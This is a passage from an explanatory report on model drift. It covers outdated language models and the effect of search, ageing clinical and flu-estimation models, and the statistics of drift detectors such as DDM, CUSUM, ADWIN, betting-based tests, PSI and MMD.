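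The older model's *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened with each month after the training period. A model trained on more recent text could beat an older one that was 60% larger.

Perplexity was highest for newly common words such as "Novichok", at 110 compared with 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document and 76 the second time, provided that the first appearance was still within the text the model could consult. These were small models by present standards, but the drop on second appearance helps to explain why giving a model recent documents can compensate for old training data.

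### More recent language models, with and without search

Later language models still become outdated, but how fast they appear to do so depends heavily on the test. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that models predicted new Wikipedia text about as well as old, but did gradually worse on newer BBC news. The results differed because the two sources cover different subjects. In a sample the researchers checked, 98% of the Wikipedia text was about historical matters, whatever the date of the article, while 92% of the BBC text was about recent events.

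*Test of Time* (2025) found that measured decline depends on the form of the question. The tested models did worse on fill-in-the-blank questions from scientific papers published after their *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which their training data is supposed to end, but showed no decline on complex questions that a language model wrote from the same papers. The paper's explanation is that rewriting makes the source unrecognisable even to a model trained on it. If so, part of the decline on the simpler questions may just reflect the unfair advantage the models had on older papers they had memorised.

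The cutoff is a poor guide to how current a model's knowledge is. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a single model can have several partial cutoffs, and the date a provider declares can differ from the measured one by months or years. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 721 questions about medical guidelines that had changed and found no sharp boundary. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, probably because newer guidance appears less often in training text.

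OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the superseded one 15%, and one of the two other wrong answers 3%, so its wrong answers were often outdated ones. The study compares guidelines of different ages at one moment, so the change in accuracy with guideline age does not measure how fast a given model degrades. The results suggest that a model can already be weak on the last few years of medicine when it is released.

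Whether search makes up for a model's outdated knowledge depends on the task and on how well the search is set up. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) asked models 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. Without search, GPT-5.2 answered 21.5% correctly, partly through good guesses. With up to five searches and five page visits it answered 74%, and with OpenAI's own search service 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 13% without search to 82% with the researchers' search tool, but reached only 40% with Anthropic's own search service.

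In the medical study, by contrast, search tools changed performance by between −3% and +14%. News articles usually state the fact needed to answer a question, but Guan and colleagues' questions require the right version of a guideline, which is probably harder to find. For forecasts of news events, *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) reports that accuracy still declined strongly over time when models were given retrieved articles, though less than without them.

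Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests and probably score better. The bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues measured how far search makes up for old knowledge at one point in time, not whether a system with search stays equally good for a year. They are working on an extension with questions whose answers change.

### Two and eight years in a hospital

Xiong and colleagues replayed 11 years of hospital records to see how quickly models of suicide risk become stale. They trained models at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, for each year from 2010 to 2020, and tested them there and at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. They define the ageing effect as the lost share of a new model's advantage over chance:

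loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

If a new model has an AUC of 0.80 and an old one 0.77 on the same patients, the loss is 10%. The table gives the average losses at Mass General Brigham.

| Training method | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT: prepares for the worst plausible mix of past and present patterns | 2.57% | 7.65% |
| Maximin: prepares for the worst case across all past years | 3.47% | 5.16% |
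| Pooled: uses all years up to the present | 5.14% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM: uses the present year and borrows from similar past years | 6.46% | 18.0% |

When Xiong and colleagues tested the Boston models on Duke's patients, TransGLM's eight-year loss rose to 24.8%. A model trained on a single year of data lost 11.5% after two years, so how a model was trained mattered about as much as its age. The model that declines most slowly is not necessarily the best. Maximin lost the least over eight years mainly because it was weaker to begin with. Its worst AUC when new was 0.721, compared with 0.833 for ADAPT.

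These losses are modest for such long periods, especially since the data span the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes and the pandemic. If a new model had an AUC of 0.80, the pooled method's eight-year loss would lower it by less than 0.04. But only three pairs of training years from 2010 to 2020 are eight years apart, so the long-term averages are based on little data. Xiong and colleagues also invented ADAPT, the method that does best overall, so an independent test would be more convincing.

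### Systems in use

Studies of working systems are rarer and harder to interpret. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that predicts deaths after surgery and ran automatically on a hospital's live records. Its AUC remained high, with a modest but statistically significant drop from the original study. This is encouraging, but the original study included outpatients and the live one did not, so the difference is not purely an effect of time. Kopanitsa's study of four clinical systems, which appeared earlier, had a cleaner design in one respect because it used the same measures and alert thresholds from validation to the end of follow-up.

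Google Flu Trends is probably the best-known public failure. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from people's searches how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, ahead of the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) analyses what went wrong. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in the 2012–13 season they were more than double the CDC's figure.

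Part of this failure came from flaws in the original model rather than from drift. Google's engineers had chosen from 50 million search terms those that best fitted 1,152 data points, which was bound to produce some matches by chance. Other terms were popular in winter for reasons unrelated to flu, so the model was partly detecting winter. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

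Lazer and colleagues thought the part of the error due to drift came largely from Google's own changes to its search engine, which they considered a likelier cause than public alarm about flu. Google had begun to suggest related search terms and to show possible diagnoses to people who entered symptoms. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu, so the same number of searches would then correspond to fewer sick people. In this report's terms, P(Y|X) changed because an upstream product changed. Google had not disclosed the search terms in the model, so outsiders could not measure how much each cause contributed. The errors were easy to see because the CDC's figures arrived within weeks, and even a projection from three-week-old CDC data was more accurate than the model.

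### Why published cases may mislead

Dramatic failures attract attention, and researchers cite a few of them repeatedly. Both Ji and colleagues and *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* use the pandemic-era sepsis alert as an example in their introductions. A model that works uneventfully for five years is much less likely to be cited. Researchers who propose a remedy for drift also have reason to test it where drift is serious. Replay studies usually leave the old model untouched, while a competent operator would repair a broken data feed or retrain the model, so these studies may overstate the losses that users of well-maintained systems experience.

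There are equally good reasons to think the true rate is higher than published cases suggest. Many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise to monitor drift routinely, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, and hospitals cannot report declines they do not measure. Companies have little incentive to publish their failures. Replay on cleaned data also omits the late and missing inputs described earlier.

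The choice of measure probably hides more degradation. Ji and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues and the main comparison in the surgery study all rely on AUC, which would not detect calibration errors like those behind the hospital bed forecasts described earlier. A survey that also measured calibration might find considerably more than 9.7%.

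## How is drift detected when correct answers arrive?

When labels arrive, a monitor can record 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. It must then determine whether the share of ones has really risen or only fluctuated by chance. Bayram and colleagues report that detectors that track errors this way are the largest group. Their main advantage is that harmless data drift does not trigger them, and their main weakness is that they need labels quickly.

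The same example illustrates most of the methods below. A model gets 10% of 1,000 labelled cases wrong, and then its error rate jumps to 20%. The detection delays below assume that errors arrive at exactly their expected rate, so real delays would vary around them.

### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), and many later detectors are variations on it. After i labelled cases, DDM computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, which measures how much p would vary by chance:

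s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

It stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two thresholds:

- Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- Drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min

In the example, p_min is 10% and s_min is 0.95%, so the drift threshold is 12.85%. After 240 more cases, the model has made 148 errors in 1,240, so p is 11.94% and s is 0.92%. Their sum, 12.86%, just passes the threshold. The warning came earlier, after about 106 of those 240 cases. Once DDM declares drift, it trains a new model only on the cases since the warning. If the error rate falls back before reaching the drift threshold, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

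Because p averages over the whole history, DDM detects drift more slowly after a long stable period. After 10,000 cases without drift instead of 1,000, it takes about 640 cases to detect the same jump. Gradual drift is even harder to detect. If the rise from 10% to 20% is spread evenly over 1,000 cases, DDM declares drift after about 890, when the error rate is already 19%. If the error rate rises only to 12% after the first 1,000 cases, p + s never reaches the 12.85% threshold except by chance, however long the problem lasts.

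Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data and on Australian electricity prices, where the task was to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. On the last day of data, a decision tree trained with DDM had an error rate of 10.4%, compared with 12.5% for a tree trained on the last year and 18.7% for one trained on everything. A day has only 48 half-hour periods, so the first two figures differ by a single error (five compared with six). The result for the last week is more convincing, with error rates of 19.9%, 24.7% and 23.5% respectively.

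Several later methods are meant to detect drift faster than DDM. The Early Drift Detection Method measures the distance between consecutive errors, which shrinks as errors become more common. Khan and Sadaoui describe it as better at detecting gradual changes but more sensitive to noise. The Reactive Drift Detection Method discards old cases, so a long record of accurate predictions no longer dilutes the effect of recent errors.

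### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control, where the statistician E. S. Page proposed it in the 1950s. It adds up how far each result exceeds what one would expect, and never lets the total fall below zero:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when g_t > h

Here x_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, μ₀ is the baseline error rate, k is an allowance for changes too small to matter, and h is the alarm threshold. With μ₀ = 0.10 and k = 0.05, each error adds 0.85 to the total and each correct answer subtracts 0.15. At a 10% error rate the total loses 0.05 per case on average, so it stays near zero. At 20% it gains 0.05 per case on average, and with h = 5 the alarm comes after about 100 cases. How long the model ran at the baseline rate before the rise makes almost no difference to this delay, because the total can't go below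 zero and so earlier correct answers can't build up a negative balance that offsets later errors.

Doubling h to 10 doubles the detection delay to about 200 cases but, by a rough calculation, also lengthens the average time between false alarms (the *average run length*) from around 2,500 cases to around 200,000. A modest increase in delay can therefore prevent many false alarms, at least when the baseline error rate is known and errors are independent. If errors come in clusters, false alarms will be much more frequent.

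CUSUM will usually miss a rise from 10% to 12%, because the rise is smaller than the allowance k and the total still tends to fall. Reducing k to 0.01 would catch it, but would also cause more false alarms unless h were raised.

The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative for cases where nobody knows the baseline in advance. It replaces μ₀ with the running mean of the results so far, x̄_i:

m_t = Σ (x_i − x̄_i − k), with an alarm when m_t − min(m_1, …, m_t) > h

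Using a running mean as the baseline is convenient, but the mean rises along with the errors. If performance declines slowly enough, each new result looks only slightly worse than a baseline that is also getting worse. This can happen with any detector that keeps updating its baseline. Comparing results with a fixed reference period avoids the problem, but it also flags changes that the operator accepted long ago.

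### ADWIN

DDM and Page-Hinkley use the whole history, while other detectors compare a recent window of fixed length with older data. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the need to fix a length by keeping one long window and trying different places to cut it in two. If the error rates of the older and newer parts differ by more than a threshold ε, ADWIN signals drift and drops the older part. In the version that Khan and Sadaoui give,

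ε = √((1/2m) ln(4|W|/δ)), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

|W| is the length of the window, n_old and n_new are the lengths of its two parts, and δ sets how cautious the detector is. The threshold is high when either part is short, since a few cases can differ a lot by chance. According to Lu and colleagues, ADWIN's inventors proved that δ limits both its false alarms and its missed changes.

The guarantee makes this version slow. With δ = 0.05, it needs about 1,600 new cases to confirm the jump from 10% to 20%. Software packages normally use a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance of the errors and reacts much sooner. ADWIN detects slow drift better than a detector with a short fixed window because it can compare this month with last year as well as with last month. It still detects a change only once one of its cuts produces a large enough difference.

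### How well do these detectors perform?

Khan and Sadaoui (2026) compared 15 methods on six artificial datasets and two real ones, the electricity prices and network traffic. Eleven of the methods watch for drift and retrain a single model when they find it. The other four are ensembles, which keep several models and reweight or replace them as performance changes. The table gives the best average AUC in each group when the base model was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from one case at a time.

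| Group | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control charts, such as EWMA (a moving average that favours recent errors) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Window methods, such as ADWIN | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Ensembles | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The ensembles did far better, but this is little evidence about detection, because Khan and Sadaoui scored the predictions that a model made after adapting and did not report detection delays or false alarms. The single-model methods were also nearly indistinguishable. On the electricity data, nine of the 11 got exactly 0.75. On some artificial data they scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, while the best ensemble scored 0.98. The single models probably did badly because of how they were retrained, since the experiments used windows of only 50 cases.

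The comparison therefore supports using an ensemble where labels are plentiful and automatic retraining is acceptable. It does not show which detector an operator should choose to alert staff, and it leaves out plain DDM, CUSUM and Page-Hinkley.

### Why repeated testing inflates false alarms

An operator could rerun a familiar statistical test after every new label, but each rerun adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the thirty daily tests described earlier. The overall risk grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, because successive tests share most of their data. For normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% with ten evenly spaced tests and about 37% with 100, and a false alarm is certain eventually if testing continues indefinitely.

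Statisticians have known since the 1940s that repeatedly checking results and stopping once they look significant produces false positives. One of them called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A monitor that runs all day does this automatically. DDM has a similar weakness because its thresholds are based on the error expected in a single comparison. It also compares each result with the best result so far, which was probably partly luck.

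Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the effect with simulated data whose true mean never changes. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound had that error rate when they checked it once, but when they checked it repeatedly as data accumulated, the share of sequences with at least one error soon rose well above 10%.

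One remedy is to divide the permitted error among all the looks, for example by giving the i-th look a share of 6/(π²i²). This is valid, but if the total is 5%, the hundredth look must be significant at the 0.0003% level. The correction does not account for the overlap between tests, so it detects real changes later than necessary.

### Betting that the model has got worse

An *anytime-valid test* solves the problem by a different route. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets, case by case, that the model's error rate is above a tolerated level ε. After t cases the gambler's wealth is

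M_t = (1 + λ₁(x₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(x₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(x_t − ε))

The stake λ_t can be anything from 0 to 1/ε, but the gambler must choose it before seeing case t. With ε = 0.10 and a stake of 1, every error multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and every correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, and it falls below 1 if the error rate is lower. So as long as the model stays within its tolerated error rate, no betting strategy makes money on average.

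Large wealth is therefore evidence that something has changed. *Ville's inequality*, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, says how strong the evidence is:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose many gamblers each start with $1 and stop on reaching $20. If more than 5% of them reached $20, their average wealth would exceed $1, which is impossible in a game that makes no money on average. Raising an alarm at $20 therefore carries at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system, no matter how often anyone checks.

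In practice, the null hypothesis that nothing harmful has changed covers many possible distributions, and a single game may not handle them all. Ramdas and colleagues describe a more general measure called an *e-process*, which can be thought of as the smallest wealth across many simultaneous games, one against each distribution the null hypothesis allows. Ville's inequality still applies, so the alarm threshold is still 1/α.

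If the error rate were 20% from the start, the gambler's wealth would typically grow by about 4.5% per case and reach $20 after 68 cases. But before drift begins, a typical gambler loses about 3% per case and is nearly broke after 1,000 cases. The average wealth of all gamblers stays at $1 during this period only because a few get very lucky. If the error rate then rose to 20%, the typical gambler would need about 760 cases to win back the losses and reach $20.

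In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) also find that the worst-case delay grows with the length of the quiet period. Their gambler bets nothing while the average error is below the tolerated level, and can set the stake using only recent cases. They tested the method on satellite images of land use, training a classifier on 11 years of images and monitoring it on the next five. Their method had the shortest delays of those that controlled false alarms. A plain running average of the errors reacted sooner but raised some alarms too early.

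Another solution is to give the gambler a fresh dollar whenever wealth falls below $1:

M_t = max(M_{t−1}, 1) × (1 + λ_t(x_t − ε))

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum that cannot fall below zero, much like CUSUM. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build a general theory of such procedures, and *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the classic CUSUM fits their definition. The betting approach therefore explains the older control charts and extends them to data whose distribution is unknown.

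The fresh dollars weaken the guarantee. A gambler who keeps receiving new money will eventually get lucky, so a false alarm will eventually occur, and the guarantee is now that the average run length is at least 1/α. A threshold of $20 is useless because it guarantees an average of only 20 cases between false alarms. A threshold of $1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 cases and detects the jump in the example after about 157. An operator who sees "α = 5%" in a monitoring tool should find out which guarantee it refers to.

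### Has performance fallen enough to matter?

Since even a harmless change will show up given enough data, Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the model's average loss, or *risk*, has risen by more than a tolerance that the operator chooses. Their method has three steps:

1. Before deployment, use labelled data to calculate an upper bound U on the model's original risk.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower bound L_t on its risk in use, with a method that remains valid under continuous checking.
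3. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + tolerance.

If the first bound fails with probability at most δ_S and the second with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The method requires no assumption about the kind of drift, but the loss must have a fixed maximum, as an error rate does. This rules out financial losses with no upper limit.

The caution built into both bounds delays the alarm. In one of their simulations, 1,000 labelled cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would come only once the lower bound passed 17.5%. If the true error rate were 20%, the lower bound would probably take a couple of thousand labels to pass that threshold. More baseline data or a larger fall in performance would shorten the delay. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show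 in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that the expected delay of their own method shrinks as the rise in loss grows.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a digit classifier on distorted images. Shifting the digits was the only distortion that consistently and seriously harmed its performance, although it arguably looks the mildest to a person. A detector that measured only how much the images had changed could easily have ranked the distortions wrongly.

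When the distribution keeps changing, their method tracks the average risk since deployment, which can hide a late decline. If a model has a 10% error rate for its first 1,000 cases and 20% afterwards, the average does not pass 15% until after another 1,000 cases. Timans and colleagues instead test the current risk, which is closer to what most operators want to know, though a brief rise in risk that has already ended can trigger an alarm.

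### Late, costly and missing labels

All the delays so far are measured in labelled cases, not days. A lender that decides on 20 loans a day would need 12 days to collect the 240 cases that DDM requires, and up to a year more if the label is whether the borrower defaults within a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts labels that arrive late or in batches, but until they arrive, the lender has to rely on monitoring without labels.

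Labels that arrive at different speeds can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 people borrow in January and 120 of them default, spread evenly over the year. By the end of March, the lender knows of 30 defaults but does not yet know whether the other 970 borrowers will default. A monitor that scored only the loans with known outcomes would show a 100% default rate. The lender should wait until every January loan has a label or compare the January group with earlier groups at the same age.

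The cost of labelling is a more common obstacle in industry. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, worked with the telecoms company Ericsson, whose experts wanted to label as few cases as possible and at times that suited them. Earlier methods that use both labelled and unlabelled data needed labels for 5% of cases on average, and sometimes for all of them. Their method, CDSeer, groups recent cases into clusters, has experts label at most about 1% of the cases, and applies those labels to similar cases. It then trains a second model on the labelled cases and uses an ordinary detector, such as DDM or Page-Hinkley, to monitor how often the second model disagrees with the deployed one.

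On Ericsson's data, CDSeer used 99% fewer labels than the best earlier method of its type, and its precision was 57.1% better. However, it measures disagreement with a second model rather than error, so an alarm may be false if the second model is wrong about some group of cases. The method also has no guarantee like Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

Labels that never arrive because of the model's own decisions are the hardest to deal with. When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. The bank measures an error rate of 5%. If 150 of the 300 people it refused would have repaid, the true error rate is 18.5%. If the economy then improves and 240 of them would repay, the true error rate rises to 27.5%, but the bank still measures 5%. Waiting longer or collecting more labels from approved applicants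 would not reveal the change.

The bank could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approves 5% of them, or 15 of the 300, each represents 20 applicants. If 12 of the 15 repay, the bank estimates that 240 of the 300 would have repaid. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 30 people, and the bank must accept some extra defaults to get it. In medicine, giving or withholding treatment at random to get labels could be unethical, so the missing outcomes may have to remain unknown.

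### Combining a few labels with cheap predictions

Random sampling also makes it possible to get more from a small labelling budget. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many from a cheap source, such as another AI model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

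cheap error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − cheap error rate) on labelled cases

The first term is precise but may be biased, because the cheap source makes mistakes. The term in brackets measures the bias and removes it. Suppose the cheap source judges 14% of 10,000 unlabelled answers to be wrong. On a random sample of 200 others, human experts find 20% wrong and the cheap source finds 15%. The estimate is 14% + (20% − 15%) = 19%.

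The benefit depends on how often the cheap source and the experts agree. The 200 expert labels alone would give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the two disagree on only 12 of the 200 cases, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, which would otherwise take about 530 expert labels. If they disagree often, the correction is so noisy that the cheap labels can make the estimate worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore multiply both cheap terms by a weight η, whose best value is

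η = Cov(true loss, cheap loss) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(cheap loss))

where n is the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. If the cheap labels are worthless, the covariance is zero and the method ignores them. The weight must come from earlier data only, for the same reason that the gambler must bet before seeing the next case. The estimate then goes into Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule and keeps its false-alarm guarantee, however bad the cheap labels are.

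In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. When the method monitored a small language model that answered questions, the average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the cheap labels and 530 without them. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a better labeller, as the cheap source, the alarm came at about step 450. In an image task, the average risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with the cheap labels and 800 without them. An earlier method that used no true labels raised no alarm in that test. These gains are useful but modest. In most of the experiments, the permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, which many operators would find too high, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

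The correction works only if the labelled cases are a random sample of current traffic. Many organisations label the cases that users complain about or that the model is least sure of, and these contain more errors than usual. In the example above, if complaints raised the labelled sample's true error rate to 40% and its cheap rate to 25%, the estimate would be 29% instead of 19%, although the model had not changed. A team with a budget for 200 labels a month should choose at least some of the cases at random and keep them separate from the complaints.

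## What can be detected without correct answers?

A lender that waits a year to learn who has defaulted still sees every application and the score its model gives it. A monitor can use this unlabelled data to test whether the inputs or outputs have changed. It can also estimate the model's accuracy, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. If P(Y|X) changes while the inputs stay the same, the unlabelled data contains no sign of the drift.

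### The population stability index

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of cases in each of several categories, or *bins*, such as bands of credit score. If q_j is the baseline share of bin j and p_j is its current share, then

PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j/q_j)

No term can be negative, so a rise in one bin does not cancel out a fall in another. In the earlier two-group example, the move from an 80/20 mix to a 50/50 mix gives

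PSI = (0.5 − 0.8) ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.141 + 0.275 = 0.416

By custom, a value below 0.1 calls for no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for some investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to an example Lewis published in 1994 without framing it as a statistical test. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary.

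The thresholds also have no fixed relation to performance. When the mix in the same example moves to 95/5, the PSI is 0.234, just short of the upper threshold, even though accuracy rises. When the relationship in group A changes instead, accuracy falls by eight points but the PSI is zero.

In a small sample, the PSI can also exceed 0.1 by chance. Suppose a bank sorts 100 current borrowers into ten bins and compares them with a very large baseline. By a standard approximation, the PSI will exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if nothing has changed. According to Potgieter and colleagues, portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers are common at some banks. In a large portfolio, the PSI can stay below 0.1 even when many borrowers change risk band. If a lender has a million borrowers in three risk bands of 50%, 30% and 20%, and 100,000 of them move from the safest band to the riskiest, the PSI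 is only 0.063.

Empty bins also cause problems for the PSI, which becomes infinite when a category appears in one population but not in the other (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). Potgieter and colleagues give a version that avoids this by skipping bins that are now empty, but it can stay low even when a whole group disappears. If group B disappeared from the 80/20 mix, this version would give 0.045. They propose using a chi-square statistic instead. The bank decides how far any bin's share may move before it matters, and the alarm threshold depends on that tolerance, the sample size and the number of bins.

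### Comparing two samples

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of a numerical feature in two samples without sorting them into bins. Suppose 30% of last year's applicants earned less than $40,000 and 42% of this year's do. The gap at $40,000 is 12 percentage points, and the KS statistic is the largest such gap at any income. The test examines one feature at a time, so it cannot detect a change in how features are related. If younger applicants start to earn more and older ones less, the distributions of age and income can both stay the same.

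*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It relies on a function k that measures how similar two cases are, from 1 for identical cases down to almost 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the old and new samples come from the same distribution, an old case resembles a new case about as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, the monitor pools the cases, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

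A third approach is to train a classifier on half of the data to tell old cases from new ones, then test it on the other half. If nothing has changed and the samples are the same size, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. On 1,000 test cases, an accuracy above about 53% is hard to attribute to chance. Staff can also look at the cases the classifier most confidently identifies as new, which helps them see what has changed.

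Images and text have thousands of dimensions, so monitors usually compress them before testing. One method that takes little computation, called *black box shift detection*, tests the deployed model's output probabilities instead of the raw input.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) carried out an influential early comparison. They altered two standard collections of small images, for example by adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing images of one class, and ran each test at a 5% significance level. KS tests on the model's outputs did best overall, detecting 47% of the shifts from 100 new images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The old-versus-new classifier detected 21%, 51% and 67%, so it needs a fairly large sample. Label shift, created by removing some or all of the images of one class, was hard to detect. With 1,000 images, the best method detected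 it only 40% of the time.

### Real changes that do no harm

A larger sample lets a test detect smaller changes. With 100 old and 100 new cases, the KS test needs a gap of about 19 percentage points for significance at the 5% level. With 10,000 of each it needs about 2 points, and with a million of each about 0.2. Real populations vary by more than that, so a service that tests a million cases a day will get an alarm almost every day. The changes that trigger these alarms are real but usually too small to matter to the operator.

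Testing many features makes false alarms more likely. If a model has 100 unrelated features and the monitor tests each at the 5% level, it will raise five alarms on average when nothing has changed, and almost certainly at least one. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error among the tests, so each feature must reach significance at the 0.05% level. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, but the monitor misses more small changes. The correction does little about the large-sample problem, because the small differences that large samples reveal are real.

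Rabanser and colleagues found two examples of harmless drift. The tests showed that the training and test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, come from different distributions, although researchers generally treat them as coming from the same one. This is partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another collection, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images from the other. The tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images.

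Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed changes that could not do harm, using two public chest X-ray models. Each model converts an image into 1,024 internal numbers, and its last layer converts those into predictions. Many different sets of internal numbers give the same predictions, so Badea and colleagues could alter the numbers without changing any prediction. An MMD test on the internal numbers detected a change in all six trials, and a test on the outputs detected none.

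Badea and colleagues also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. Both tests raised false alarms on unaltered images only 3% to 7% of the time, so the gap arose because they measured different things, not because either was faulty. Both X-ray models fell short of the accuracy standard the researchers had set in advance, but two models with higher accuracy gave the same result in the trials with unchanged predictions.

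A test on internal numbers can miss shifts that a test on outputs detects. With the two more accurate models, Badea and colleagues also shifted the outputs on purpose. The four larger shifts made the predicted probabilities less accurate, and the output test detected all of them, while the test on internal numbers detected none. Monitoring inputs makes sense for a team that mainly wants to catch broken data feeds, but a team that mainly cares about predictions should monitor outputs as well.

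### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared drift alarms with measured performance before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 by a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that detects 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later period, with a 30-day gap between the two. An MMD test on the compressed images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay, even though the model's average AUC barely changed.

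Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift. For most operators, it matters more that a clear drift alarm can occur while the main measure of performance stays level. The level AUC in this study does not prove that the drift was harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC could not show whether the model was misleading doctors about patients who had it. The labels came from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote them. Kore and colleagues also did not correct the drift test's p-values for repeated testing, which is a weakness of the test.

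Kore and colleagues also simulated changes in the patient population, this time with samples of 4,000 images. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients aged 65 and over it detected nothing until the increase reached 30%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the test protects all groups equally well. The researchers could not explain the difference.

Sample size mattered here too. With 4,000 images, the test detected an increase in male patients once it reached 40%, but with 500 images it didn't detect one even at 50%. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Average performance hardly changed in most of these simulations either, but scores for individual findings moved more, so some real changes probably didn't show up in the averages.

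### Why some drift is invisible

The limit on what unlabelled data can reveal follows from a short argument. A label-free monitor is a rule that takes old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs and decides whether to raise an alarm. The model's outputs add no information, because a fixed model computes them from the inputs. Now consider two possibilities:

1. Nothing has changed, and the model is still 90% accurate.
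2. P(X) is the same, but the correct answer to every yes-or-no case has flipped, so the model is 10% accurate.

The monitor receives data from the same distribution in both cases, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it detects the collapse in accuracy 5% of the time. More data or a better algorithm cannot improve on this. The argument also applies to any less extreme change in P(Y|X) alone, such as the property reader's change of interests.

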